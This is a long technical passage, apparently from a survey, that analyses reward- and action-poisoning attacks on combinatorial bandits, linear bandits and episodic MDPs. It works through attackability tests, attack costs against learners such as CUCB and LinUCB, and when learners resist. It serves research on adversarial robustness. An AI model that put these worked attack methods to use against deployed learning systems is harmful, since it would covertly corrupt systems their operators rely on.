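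| Value of a super arm | Mean rewards weighted by expected visits |
| Oracle | Planning with the known transitions |

With 10 states and 2 actions, the learner has 20 means to estimate, although there are 2⁵⁰ policies. Both conditions on the value hold. The weights are never negative, so raising a mean reward cannot lower a policy's value. Because the value is a weighted sum, changing the means from μ to μ′ changes the value by at most Σ n(s, a) |μ(s, a) − μ′(s, a)|.

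The appendix calls n(s, a) the probability of triggering the base arm, but n can exceed 1, because an agent that stays in one state for five steps can visit the same pair five times. The proof still holds, because n is at most H times the probability of visiting the pair at all, so the smoothness condition is met with c = H. *Combinatorial Multivariant Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications to Episodic Reinforcement Learning and Beyond* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by giving every step its own set of base arms. An episode then triggers each base arm at most once, with a probability equal to the occupancy measure. The example would then have 100 base arms instead of 20.

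The oracle works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, it picks the action in each state with the highest optimistic reward. One step earlier, it adds the expected value of the next state to each reward and again picks the highest total, and so on back to the start. For 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, it computes 100 totals and finds the best of the 2⁵⁰ policies exactly.

Without the transitions, the learner could not compute those expected values. Liu and colleagues handle unknown transitions by treating them as base arms too, with the next state as the outcome. Their oracle searches jointly over policies and plausible transition probabilities. For S states and A actions, the regret is of order √(H³SAT) up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. They describe their work as the first link between episodic reinforcement learning and combinatorial bandits,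 although Balasubramanian and colleagues had presented a simpler link in an appendix the year before. Liu and colleagues do not study attacks, so the gap test still requires known transitions.

For policies, the gap is the target policy's true value minus the best value that any other policy earns when the reward is 0 for every state-action pair that the target never visits. Policies that differ from the target only in states it never reaches behave exactly like it and earn the same value. The formula makes sense only if these policies and the target count as a single super arm, because otherwise the gap could never be positive.

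An attacker can find the sign of the gap by setting the rewards that the target policy cannot reach to 0 and solving the resulting MDP with ordinary planning. The gap is positive if the target is the only optimal policy and negative if another policy has a higher value.

Balasubramanian and colleagues present the corollary as the first result that determines whether a given reinforcement learning environment is attackable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, whose later paper shares three authors with theirs, cite the theorem for combinatorial bandits but write that reinforcement learning still lacked such a criterion.

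### Two versions of one choice

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, L and R, each of which gives a reward of 0.3. The agent then moves to state A with probability 0.1 if it chose L and 0.9 if it chose R, and otherwise moves to state B. It receives a further reward of 1 in A or 0 in B, and the episode ends. The attacker wants the agent to choose L.

| | L | R | A | B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
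| Mean reward | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Expected visits when choosing L | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected visits when choosing R | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Choosing L can lead to either A or B, so the only reward the agent cannot collect after choosing L is the 0.3 for choosing R. Even if the attacker lowers that reward to 0, R is still worth 0.9. The gap is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so the attacker cannot induce L with only a small amount of poisoning.

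To succeed, the attacker would have to falsify the reward in A as well. If he changes it to 0 on five eighths of all visits and also removes the reward for choosing R, both actions are worth 0.3375, and slightly more tampering makes L worth more. But an agent that chooses L still reaches A in one episode out of ten, so the attacker has to make more than 62,500 changes over a million episodes, and the number grows in proportion to T.

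The permitted range of rewards matters here too. An attacker who could report a reward below −0.5 for choosing R could make R worth less than 0.4, and would need to report that reward only when the agent chose R. Ma and colleagues do not limit the range of rewards, so their attacks work for every target.

If both actions instead lead to A half the time and R pays 0.6, then L is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and R is worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. An agent that chooses L never receives the 0.6, and without it R is worth only 0.5. The gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so the attacker can induce L by changing the reward to 0 whenever the agent chooses R.

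Against CUCB, this attack needs to change very few rewards. Both actions lead to A and B equally often, so the estimates for those states add the same amount to each action, and only the immediate rewards affect the choice. If L always gives a reward of exactly 0.3, CUCB chooses R only while the bonus √(3 ln t / 2N) for R is at least 0.3. Over a million episodes, CUCB therefore chooses R at most about 230 times, and the attacker changes one reward each time.

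R is the better action in both versions. In the first, its advantage comes from A, which the agent also visits when it chooses L. In the second, its advantage comes from a reward that the agent receives only when it chooses R, and the attacker can remove that reward without changing anything the target uses.

### A learner that sees only totals

The first version prevents an attacker from forcing L with few reward changes only if the learner observes each reward separately. Suppose instead that the learner observes only the total return of each episode and keeps one average for L and another for R. The attacker leaves episodes with L unchanged and sets every reward to 0 in episodes with R. The learner records an average of 0.4 for L and 0 for R, so it comes to prefer L. If the learner uses UCB1 and returns lie between 0 and 1.3, the standard bound allows about 1,170 episodes with R in a million,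 and each needs at most two changes.

This attack sets the reward for A to 1 after L and 0 after R. The learner does not detect the inconsistency because it does not pool its observations of A across the two cases. CUCB does pool them, so its average for A combines true rewards from episodes with L and false rewards from episodes with R.

The same attack on CUCB never finishes. The probability of reaching A is 0.8 higher with R than with L, so once the bonuses are small, L looks better only if 0.8 times the average for A is below 0.3, which means the average must stay below 0.375. On average, each episode with L adds 0.1 true observations of A, and each episode with R adds 0.9 false ones. The average returns to 0.375 after about 5.4 episodes with L for each one with R, and CUCB then tries R again. It chooses R in roughly 16 percent of episodes, and the attacker has to make almost 300,000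 changes in a million episodes.

Both results are consistent with the theorem, because a target counts as unattackable if the attack fails against at least one suitable learner, and here it fails against CUCB. Q-learning pools what it learns about A in the same way, but the proof covers only CUCB.

A learner that works only from average returns would still fail if it used its knowledge of how often each action leads to A to estimate A's reward. The averages of 0.4 for L and 0 for R are consistent with an environment in which L itself gives a reward of 0.4 and all other rewards are 0. L is the best policy in that environment, so any no-regret learner that relies on these averages must choose L almost all the time.

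## What the reduction to a bandit leaves out

The sign of the gap determines whether an attacker can make every no-regret learner follow the target policy by changing a small number of rewards, or whether at least one learner will resist. This result holds only after enough episodes. It also assumes that no other policy ties with the target, that the attacker knows which target to aim at, and that every reported reward stays within a fixed range. Changing any of these conditions can change the result.

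### States the target rarely visits

The theorem of Balasubramanian and colleagues applies only after a number of episodes polynomial in 1/p\*, where p\* is the smallest positive probability with which any policy triggers any base arm. In an MDP this probability can be tiny. If the agent reaches a state only after 20 steps that each succeed half the time, 1/p\* is 2²⁰, or about one million.

The agent chooses between L and R, which both pay 0.3. It then lands in A, which pays 1, or B, which pays 0. R leads to A with probability 0.9. Suppose that L leads to A only after 20 such steps, which pay nothing, and that any failure leads to B. L is then worth 0.3, while R is worth 0.9 even if the attacker removes its immediate reward. The gap is −0.6, so the environment counts as intrinsically robust against L.

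Over a million episodes, however, the attacker can make CUCB choose L almost every time. Whenever the agent chooses R, the attacker reports rewards of 0 for both R and A. CUCB then chooses R again only while the bonuses for R and A total more than 0.3, which happens at most about 870 times, so the attack takes roughly 1,700 reward changes. CUCB would learn A's true reward if it observed A after choosing L, but that happens about once in a million episodes, and the attacker can falsify that reward too.

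In the long run, the number of changes does grow in proportion to T, as the theorem requires. To keep the average for A below one third, the attacker has to falsify the reward on two thirds of the visits to A that follow L. That adds about 640 changes per billion episodes, so the number of changes can be linear in T and still be too small for anyone to notice.

In this example, the theorem's guarantee applies only after a long time. Its proof allows CUCB to play the target up to 4mN₀/p\* times before it resists the attack, where m is the number of base arms and N₀ is the number of observations CUCB needs of each one. With 24 base arms, this limit would be about 100 million episodes even if N₀ were 1.

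Wang and Chen had already removed 1/p\* from the regret bound for CUCB, since a base arm that seldom occurs also adds little to the reward. Under attack the factor returns because the agent can learn false rewards from one policy, which visits A often, and needs the target policy to correct them. Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate this with three base arms. The target always triggers b and sometimes triggers a, with a small probability p, while its rival always triggers a and c. (With the means they give, 1/2 for a and b and 1/4 for c, the gap comes to p/2, which is positive, so the target is attackable after all. A mean of 0.3 for b gives the negative gap that their argument needs.)

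The definition of p\* is also stricter than necessary. It covers all policies, so a remote state that only an irrelevant policy can reach raises the thresholds. The proof that CUCB resists the attack needs only the smallest probability under the target policy.

Rarely visited states hindered the attacker of a Q-learning agent, who had to get the agent to a distant state before he could influence what it learned there. In this example, such states help the attacker because the agent seldom visits the one state where it could get evidence that its estimates are wrong.

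### Policies that tie

Many policies in an MDP differ from the target policy only in states the target never reaches, and the gap can be positive only if they and the target are counted as one super arm. All episodes start in the same state, so a policy's choices for the other states at the first step never matter. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 2⁹ = 512 policies, including the target itself, behave exactly like any given target.

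Balasubramanian and colleagues do not group the duplicates in their definition. Taken literally, the definition gives every target that has duplicates a gap of at most 0, and the theorem does not cover a gap of exactly 0. The attacker cannot avoid this by accepting all the duplicates as targets, because the gap of a set is the largest gap of any member, and the definition still compares each member with the rest of the set.

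The repair is to treat two policies as the same super arm if they choose the same action in every state they can reach at each step. Both halves of the proof still hold. If the gap is positive, every episode with a policy that doesn't duplicate the target adds at least the gap to the learner's regret, so such episodes remain rare. The attacker doesn't need to change any rewards when the learner switches between duplicates, because they visit only states and actions that the target can reach. If the gap is negative, the proof relies on a policy that earns strictly more than the target, which a duplicate cannot do. The October 2023 version of the paper applies the theorem to MDPs without this change.

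The same problem affects another of its applications, cascading bandits. A site shows a user an ordered list of items, and the user clicks on the first one that appeals. The order does not affect the chance of a click, so all orderings of the same items tie. Balasubramanian and colleagues let the attacker accept any ordering and conclude that the gap is never negative. By their definition, however, the gap is exactly 0 for any list of two or more items, which leaves the case undecided. Their experiment with 5,000 films from the MovieLens ratings data suggests that the repaired definition is the right one, because target plays grew linearly while the attack cost grew sublinearly.

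Some ties remain even after the repair. If the target's last action has a mean reward of 0 and rewards cannot be negative, the attacker cannot make an alternative look worse. The outcome then depends on how the learner breaks ties.

### Repeated visits

Because an agent can visit the same state and action several times in one episode, the paper's triggering "probability" is the expected number of visits. The theorem still holds with a smoothness constant equal to the episode length H, but its bounds change.

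The original bound on the number of changes was m × R(T)/gap, because the attacker changed at most m outcomes per round. In an MDP, the attacker may have to change one reward at each of the H steps, so the correct bound is H × R(T)/gap. This is a quarter of the original bound with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, but 50 times the original with 2 base arms and 100 steps. The number of observations CUCB needs before it resists the attack also rises, by a factor of up to H². Since H can be large even when there are few base arms, "polynomial" has to mean polynomial in H as well.

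Using one base arm for all visits to a state and action also affects which targets are attackable. Suppose there is one state and two steps, and action a gives a reward of 0.3 and action b gives 0.8. The attacker wants the agent to take a first and then b. This target uses both actions, so there are no rewards outside it for the attacker to lower. Its total reward is 1.1, while taking b twice gives 1.6, so the gap is −0.5 and the target is not attackable.

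Suppose the learner keeps a separate average for each step, as in Liu, Wang and colleagues' construction. The target uses a only at the first step and b only at the second, so the attacker can report a reward of 0 for b at the first step and for a at the second. Taking b twice is then worth 0.8, and the gap is now 1.1 − 0.8 = +0.3.

The environment is the same in both cases. A learner that knows rewards do not vary from step to step can check the false report about b at the first step against the true reward at the second. A learner that allows for such variation cannot make this check, so its extra flexibility makes it easier to attack.

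### An attacker who does not know the mean rewards

The attack for a positive gap does not use the mean rewards, so an attacker with one particular target can run it without knowing the sign of the gap. The attack will work if the gap is positive.

The attacker's ignorance matters when he would accept any of several targets but only one is attackable. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example in which finding that target takes exponentially long. The version below has 20 possible targets and sets their parameter ε to 0.1.

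| Super arm | Base arms it triggers | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Pair j, for j = 1 to 20 | aⱼ and bⱼ | 1.7, or 1.9 for one special pair |
| Bundle | b₁ to b₂₀ | 18.9 |
| Safe option | None | 1.8 |

Every b has a mean of 0.9. Every a has a mean of 0.8, except the special one, whose mean is 1. The value of a pair is the sum of its two means, and the bundle gives 0.9 on top of the sum of all the b's. The attacker accepts any pair.

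If the attacker knows which pair is special, he reports 0 for every other base arm. The bundle is then worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, the same as the safe option, and the special pair wins by 0.1. No other pair can win, because the safe option beats them all by 0.1 and has no base arms whose rewards he could falsify.

An attacker who does not know the special pair has to observe the a's, and aⱼ appears only when the learner plays pair j. CUCB caps its optimistic estimates at 1. It plays pair 1 only if two conditions hold:

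- The estimates for a₁ and b₁ add up to at least 1.8, or it would choose the safe option.
- The estimate for every other b is at most 0.1, or it would choose the bundle.

The attacker therefore has to make b₂ look almost worthless before CUCB will play pair 1, and then raise the estimate for b₂ to at least 0.8 before CUCB will play pair 2. Only the bundle can provide the observations needed to raise the estimate, because CUCB will not play pair 2 until the estimate has risen.

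Suppose b₂ has x observations by the time CUCB plays pair 1. Their average is at most 0.1, and so is the bonus. To reach an estimate of 0.8, the average has to rise to about 0.7, which takes at least 2x further observations, even if every one of them is 1. (The paper's lemma puts this factor at 6 instead of 2, because it drops a 3 in the algebra, but the growth is exponential either way.)

The bundle triggers all the b's at once, so while b₂ recovers, b₃ also collects observations, and the attacker has to keep their reported values low. The number of observations he has to outweigh therefore triples with each new pair. It starts at about 1,000, because the bonus takes that many observations to fall to 0.1. By the tenth pair it is about 20 million, and by the twentieth it is more than a trillion. CUCB plays the bundle in all these rounds, so the attacker has to falsify reports without getting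 his target played.

The special pair is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the attacker has a one-half chance of missing it in ten attempts. By letting the number of pairs grow, Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that no attack can reliably succeed against CUCB within a polynomial number of rounds if the attacker doesn't know the means. An attacker who knows them can succeed in polynomial time in the same environment. Earlier work had found that for ordinary and linear bandits, knowing the environment does not affect whether they can be attacked.

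They conclude that attacks on combinatorial bandits are difficult in practice and that no general strategy exists. This conclusion is too broad to rest on one constructed example. The attacker in that example could pick a pair at random and succeed one time in 20. For spanning trees the gap is never negative, so barring ties the attacker can choose any tree and attack without knowing any edge weights, as they point out. They leave open the case of shortest paths, where the gap can be positive or negative.

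The theorem also does not directly cover MDPs, and its example does not translate easily. If b₁ to b₂₀ are states along a path, an agent that passes through a₅ and b₅ could continue through b₆ to b₂₀, which would add policies that the original example lacks. An attacker who would accept many different policies may well face a similar search problem in an MDP, but the paper does not prove this.

### Unknown transitions and bounded rewards

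The reduction assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. This assumption is unnecessary when the gap is positive, because the proof uses only the learner's regret on the altered rewards. The attack therefore also works against a learner that has to discover the transitions, as long as its regret is low. The assumption matters when the gap is negative, because the proof then has CUCB plan with the true transitions. Balasubramanian and colleagues expect similar methods to cover unknown transitions but leave this to future work.

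The attacker, too, needs some information about the transitions, because he has to know which states the target policy reaches. Without it, he can follow a simpler rule and change a reward only when the agent's action differs from the target's in that state. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) impose this rule in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, where the attacker has to make the target the best choice in every state and at every step. They justify the rule by the attack cost, as in the bandit attacks.

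They show that an attacker who follows this rule can fail when rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Their example has two states, X and Y, and two steps. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other.

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| In X | 0.25 | 1 |
| In Y | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to stay in whatever state it is in. If the agent starts in X, staying twice earns 0.5 in total. The attacker can't lower the reward for switching to Y below 0, and the rule forbids changing the 0.6 reward for staying in Y. Switching to Y and then staying there therefore earns at least 0.6, so the agent prefers it.

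How much this proves depends on where the episodes start. If they all start in X, an agent that follows the target never reaches Y. The attacker could then break the rule with little poisoning by reporting 0.4 for staying in Y and 0 for every switch. Staying becomes the best action in both states, and the attacker alters rewards only when the agent deviates. The gap test gives the same result. The target earns 0.5, and the best alternative, which stays and then switches, earns 0.25 once the attacker has removed the reward for switching, so the gap is +0.25.

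If half the episodes start in Y, the target's average return includes the 0.6 and comes to 0.85. A policy that switches out of X and stays in Y averages 0.9 even when switching gives no reward. The gap is −0.05, so the target is unattackable in this case. Rangi and colleagues allow the starting state to be fixed or random, and their impossibility result holds without the extra rule only when the target regularly visits Y.

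Removing the limits on rewards removes the obstacle. An attacker who knows the environment can report, for any action that the target would not take,

(value of the target's action here) − (expected value of the target in the next state) − ε.

Any deviation then lowers the agent's return by exactly ε. In X at the first step, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.6 − ε, so the attacker must report a reward below −0.1 for switching. The attack therefore fails when the lowest possible reward is 0. In the original L-or-R example, where L leads to A with probability 0.1, reporting a reward of −1 for R makes the value of L 0.5 higher than that of R.

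An attacker who does not know the environment can replace these values with pessimistic guesses. Rangi and colleagues have him record the true rewards and compute upper and lower confidence bounds for the mean of each one. At step h he reports

(lower bound for the target's action) − ε − (H − h) × (highest upper bound − lowest lower bound).

The last term is the difference between the most that the remaining H − h steps could earn after a deviation and the least they could earn otherwise. The penalty is large enough whatever the transitions are, so the attacker never has to learn them. In the L-or-R example with ε = 0.1, he reports −0.8 for R once his estimates have settled, whereas he would report −0.6 if he knew the transitions.

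Against a learner whose regret is of order √T, this attack changes on the order of √T/ε rewards, ignoring logarithms and powers of H. If the attacker doesn't know the environment, the total size of the changes grows by a factor of only about √(log T). But the size of each change grows with the length of the episode. With 100 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty for a deviation at the first step is about −99, which a simple range check would catch.

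### Changing rewards and actions together

An attacker may be able to replace the agent's action before it takes effect. Rangi and colleagues give the example of poachers who might interfere with both the feedback and the movements of drones patrolling a conservation area. They show that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, such an attacker can enforce any target policy whose actions all have a positive mean reward.

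Whenever the agent picks an action other than the target's, the attacker carries out the target's action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent learns as if its own action had been carried out. All actions in a given state now lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so the agent's choice affects only its immediate reward, which is genuine for the target's action and 0 for any other.

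Suppose the agent in X tries to switch. The attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0 instead of 0.25. The agent can then earn at most 0.25 over the two steps, compared with 0.5 for staying twice. Each deviation lowers the agent's expected reward by at least the smallest mean reward of any action that the target takes, here 0.25, so the number of deviations is at most the regret divided by 0.25. A learner with a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes would deviate at most 4,000 times, and the attacker would replace one action and change one reward each time.

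For learners with regret of order √T, the total cost of the attack is therefore also of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The attacker only needs to know which action the target policy would take in each state, and doesn't need to know or estimate anything about the environment. The bound becomes useless if one of the target policy's actions yields almost no reward, because the attacker can then hardly make the alternatives look worse.

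No attack can do much better against all such learners. Rangi and colleagues point to an existing robust algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C² when the attacker's changes total C. If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and the learner still follows the best policy almost all the time.

This attack relies on a learner that does not know the transitions, so it would not work on the learner in the reduction, which does. In the L-or-R example, the attacker carries out L whenever the agent chooses R, so R appears to lead to A only 10 percent of the time. CUCB does not estimate this probability but plans with the true value of 0.9, and it learns from its visits to A that A gives a reward of 1. It therefore still values R at 0.9 or more and keeps choosing it, so the attacker has to intervene in almost every episode. The mismatch between the observed 10 percent and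 the true 90 percent would also reveal the attack.

### Changing only the actions

An attacker who can replace actions but not rewards can only make a choice look as bad as some other available action. In the example of Rangi and colleagues, this is not enough to give the agent a reason to prefer staying in X. When the agent decides to switch, the attacker can either let it switch, which earns more than staying, or make it stay, which earns the same as choosing to stay.

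The target there fails a condition that Liu and Lai set out in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*. In every state and at every step, the target's action must be better than the worst available action, assuming the agent follows the target afterwards. If this holds, the attacker can replace any non-target action with the worst one, so that every alternative looks worse than the target. If the target's smallest lead over the worst action is Δ, the expected number of replaced actions is at most R(T)/Δ.

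The L-or-R example violates the condition because L is the worse of only two actions. Adding an undesirable third action, Quit, which ends the episode with no reward, makes the agent easier to attack. The gap for L stays at −0.5, so changing only a few rewards is still not enough. But an attacker who replaces every R with Quit makes R appear to earn nothing, and the agent learns to choose L.

The following table compares the options of the different attackers, for an agent that does not know the transitions. L is worth 0.4 throughout.

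| What the attacker does when the agent chooses R | Apparent value of R | Lead of L |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 0 for R | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Reports −1 for R | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Carries out L and reports 0 for the choice | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Carries out Quit, with true rewards | 0 | +0.4 |

An attacker could also swap the two actions, so that the environment carries out R when the agent chooses L, and L when it chooses R. This would teach the agent to choose L without needing a third option. But Liu and Lai point out that the attacker would have to replace almost every action, and the agent would still earn as much as before, because the environment would keep carrying out the best action.

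An attacker who does not know the environment first has to find the worst action in each state. Liu and Lai propose the LCB-H attack to do this. When the agent deviates from the target, LCB-H usually carries out the target's action, but with probability 1/H it carries out the action with the lowest lower confidence bound on its value. The attacker then uses the true rewards that follow to estimate how bad that action is.

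These trials complicate the attacker's estimates of what each action is worth if the agent follows the target afterwards. He therefore discards the rest of an episode after trying a bad action. For every deviation that he corrected to the target's action, he weights the remaining rewards by H/(H − 1) to make up for the discarded cases. With a trial probability of 1/H, the combined weight never exceeds e, about 2.7, so a few episodes cannot dominate the estimate. More frequent trials would find the worst action sooner but make the estimates noisier.

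Liu and Lai prove that the number of replaced actions is at most of order

H × regret/Δ + SAH⁴ log(T)/Δ²,

for S states, A actions and T steps in total. The second term is the cost of finding the worst actions. The regret in this bound is dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy in each separate episode. It is a more demanding measure than ordinary regret, and the attack requires it because the replacement actions change over time, which makes the environment appear to change too. A learner that guarantees low regret only in a fixed environment is not covered by this result. For one such learner, an optimistic version of Q-learning called UCB-H, Liu and Lai prove separately that the cost is logarithmic in T, although their bound contains a factor of H¹⁰.

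They tested the attack on a ring of ten states with five actions, using three learners and a billion episodes of ten steps. They picked the target at random after excluding the worst action in each state. The number of replaced actions grew like log T for all three learners, and LCB-H did nearly as well as an attacker who knew the environment and intervened with the same probability. Against UCB-H, the agent departed from the target in at most about 2 percent of steps. The bound is much weaker, because its second term, with a constant of 307, exceeds the total of ten billion steps unless the target beats the worst action by at least about 0.7 in every state.

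## Linear bandits and linear MDPs: a test for whether a target can be induced

In a combinatorial bandit, an attacker is more constrained when rival choices share base arms with the target. Features can also link choices that share no base arms. In a linear bandit, every arm has a known feature vector x and a mean reward of x · θ, where θ is a vector of unknown weights shared by all arms. For example, a news site might describe each article by a few numbers, such as its length and age, and treat its expected reward as a weighted sum of them. Because all arms share the same weights, one reward, genuine or false, changes the learner's estimates for many arms.

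Suppose three arms have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the attacker wants the learner to pull the third. The third arm's mean reward is the average of the other two for any θ, so it can never be strictly best. If θ = (0.9, 0.3), for example, the mean rewards are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. If the attacker reported 0 for the first two arms, a learner that kept a separate average for each arm would prefer the third, but a learner that used the features would not.

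LinUCB, a standard algorithm for linear bandits, estimates θ from all past rewards by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Like UCB, it then adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward. The bonus is larger for feature directions it has seldom observed. In this example, LinUCB never pulls the third arm, no matter how much the attacker changes the rewards. The third arm's estimate is always the average of the other two, and its bonus is always smaller than the average of theirs, so at least one of the other arms has a higher total.

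Suppose the target is instead at (0.6, 0.6), where its true reward is 0.72. The attacker wants to leave this reward unchanged, because the learner will collect it in nearly every round. He therefore needs a false θ whose two weights also add up to 1.2. The best choice is (0.6, 0.6), which gives the other arms 0.6 each and puts the target 0.12 ahead. He reports 0.6 instead of 0.9 for the first arm, and 0.6 instead of 0.3 for the second. The second change makes a non-target arm look better, but it keeps the reports consistent with a single θ, which the learner's regret guarantee requires. A learner with a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds would pull the other arms at most about 8,300 times, for a total change of about 2,500.

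### The attackability index

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, turn this reasoning into a test for any linear bandit. The attacker looks for a false θ̃ that gives the target the largest possible lead ε:

maximise ε subject to

(target) · θ̃ = (target) · θ,

(target) · θ̃ ≥ x · θ̃ + ε for every other arm x,

‖θ̃‖ ≤ 1.

The program is convex, and they call the largest ε the attackability index. They prove that the bandit is attackable if the index is positive, and that otherwise at least one no-regret learner resists every attack whose cost is o(T).

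In their example, the target is (0, 1), the other arms are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and θ = (1, 1), so the target's reward is 1 and the others' rewards are 3 and 1. To keep the target's reward at 1, the attacker must leave the second weight at 1. If the first weight is t, the other arms' rewards are 2 + t and 2 − t. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which exceeds the target's reward by at least 1. Without the third arm, the attacker could set t = −2 and lower the best arm's reward from 3 to 0, so the third arm protects the learner even though its original reward is no higher than the target's.

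These examples follow a geometric rule, which ignores the norm bound ‖θ̃‖ ≤ 1 and assumes that the target's reward is positive. If some weighted average of the other arms' feature vectors equals c times the target's vector, then the best of those arms has a reward at least c times the target's under every permitted θ̃. The index is therefore (1 − c) times the target's reward, where c is the largest such multiple. The largest c is 2 in the example of Wang, Xu and Wang, 1 for the target (0.5, 0.5) and 5/6 for the target (0.6, 0.6), which gives the last target an index of 0.72 × 1/6 = 0.12.

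If no weighted average of the other arms' vectors is a multiple of the target's vector, the attacker can make the target's lead as large as he likes. This condition holds in an ordinary bandit because each arm has its own feature. Wang and colleagues conclude that every ordinary bandit is attackable, but their proof does not check the norm bound. Suppose an ordinary bandit has three arms with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9, and the third is the target. The attacker has to push the other two below −0.9, but any θ̃ that does so has a norm greater than 1, which violates the bound. The index is −0.59, so by their own theorem this bandit is not attackable.

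If the index is positive, the attack on (0.6, 0.6) works in general, because a no-regret learner pulls the other arms in only o(T) rounds.

Wang and colleagues also show that LinUCB resists attack when the index is not positive. As with CUCB, if an attack with o(T) cost made LinUCB choose the target in almost every round, genuine rewards would outweigh the false ones and the estimate of the target's reward would approach its true value. The attacker could still change the estimated weights in directions perpendicular to the target's features, because the target's rewards give no information about those directions. But for LinUCB to keep choosing the target, its estimated θ would have to rank the target above every other arm. That estimate would then solve the program with a positive ε, which is impossible when the index is not positive.

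According to the theorem, a target with an index of exactly 0 is unattackable. This is true for the target (0.5, 0.5), but not in general. Suppose there is only one feature, with value 1 for the target and 0.5 for the other arm, and the true θ is 0, so both arms have mean reward 0. The index is then 0. An attacker who adds T^(−1/4) to the target's rewards and half as much to the other arm's makes the target best by half of T^(−1/4). The changes total at most T^(3/4), and a learner with regret of order √T pulls the other arm at most on the order of T^(3/4) times. Both grow more slowly than T, so the attack succeeds. The proof does not account for changes to the target's own rewards that shrink as T grows but still outweigh the learner's bonuses.

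### An attacker who does not know θ

The program depends on the true θ only through the target's mean reward, so an attacker who does not know θ has to estimate only that number. In the two-stage attack of Wang and colleagues, the attacker first looks for a false parameter θ₀ that makes the target best, and gives up if none exists. For the first T₁ rounds, he reports rewards from θ₀. The learner soon settles on the target, and the attacker records its true rewards. He then solves the program using their average, and in the second stage he falsifies only the other arms' rewards.

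The learner's data still include the false rewards for the target from the first stage. Against LinUCB, the attacker offsets them all with a single reward, the first one from the target in the second stage. For the target (0.6, 0.6), the best θ₀ is about (0.71, 0.71), which gives the target 0.85 instead of 0.72. After 1,000 pulls, the offsetting reward has to be about −128, which would be conspicuous. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a homogeneity test could detect the switch between the stages.

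A longer first stage improves the estimate, but the attacker changes nearly every reward while it lasts. Against LinUCB, the best length is of order √T, which makes the total change of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Wang and colleagues also attack Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate a total change of o(√T). There the best first stage is shorter, of order T^(2/5), and the total change is of order T^(4/5). For a million rounds, the two totals are about 32,000 and 63,000, ignoring constants. The robust algorithm forces the attacker to make a larger total change, but it cannot prevent the attack, because that total exceeds what the algorithm was designed to tolerate.

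Wang and colleagues simulated the two-stage attack and the one in which the attacker knows θ, with 30 arms, 10 features and 10,000 rounds. Both attacks got both algorithms to pull the target in a steadily growing number of rounds at sublinear cost. They redrew each environment until the index was positive, so the simulations do not test whether environments with a negative index are safe. The simulations also leave open whether an attacker who does not know θ can use one attack against every no-regret learner.

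### From linear bandits to linear MDPs

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to episodic MDPs in which features determine both the rewards and the transitions. In a linear MDP, every state and action has a vector φ(s, a) of d features, and at each step h

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h,

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) P_h,1(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) P_h,d(s′).

The next state thus comes from a mixture of d fixed distributions, and the features are the weights of the mixture. The expected value of the next state is also a weighted sum of the features, so the Q-value of every state and action has the form φ(s, a) · w_h. A learner can therefore estimate d weights per step instead of a separate value for every state and action. The feature vectors have length at most 1, each θ_h has length at most √d, and the true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

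The attacker chooses false reward weights θ†_h for every step. Let π† be the target policy, and let Q†(s, a) be the return, under the false rewards, from taking action a in state s and following the target afterwards. The program is

maximise ε subject to, at every step h and in every state s that the target can reach at that step,

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a,
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h,

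and, at every step,

3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d.

The first constraint requires the target's action to have the highest value in every state the agent sees while following the target. The second leaves the target's rewards unchanged, so the attacker alters nothing when the agent obeys. The third is meant to limit the size of the false rewards. The transitions stay the same, so each Q† is a linear function of the false weights and the program is again convex. By the theorem, the environment is attackable if and only if the largest ε is positive.

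Policies that differ from the target only in states it never reaches cause no ties here, because the program excludes those states. An attacker who would accept several actions in some states can use a single program if all the acceptable policies reach the same states. Otherwise he has to solve a separate program for each policy.

With one step per episode, Q† is the immediate reward, and the program becomes the one for linear bandits, with √d instead of 1 as the norm bound. One-hot features are the other extreme. Each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, which gives a tabular MDP where the attacker can change each reward separately. Features between these extremes can make an environment intrinsically robust even when the attack would succeed if the attacker could change the same rewards separately, as the target (0.5, 0.5) shows.

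### Why a negative result protects the agent

If the largest ε is positive, the attacker reports the reward φ(s, a) · θ†_h whenever the agent departs from the target, and the argument for bandits also applies here.

If ε is negative, a version of LSVI-UCB, which extends LinUCB to several steps, resists the attack. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it uses ridge regression at each step to predict the reward plus the best estimated value of the next state, then adds a bonus for uncertainty. If this learner followed the target in almost all episodes, its estimates for the target's actions would again approach the truth, first at the last step and then at each earlier one. The attacker could then influence the estimates only in feature directions that the target's actions do not cover, and because ε is negative, this would not be enough to induce the target.

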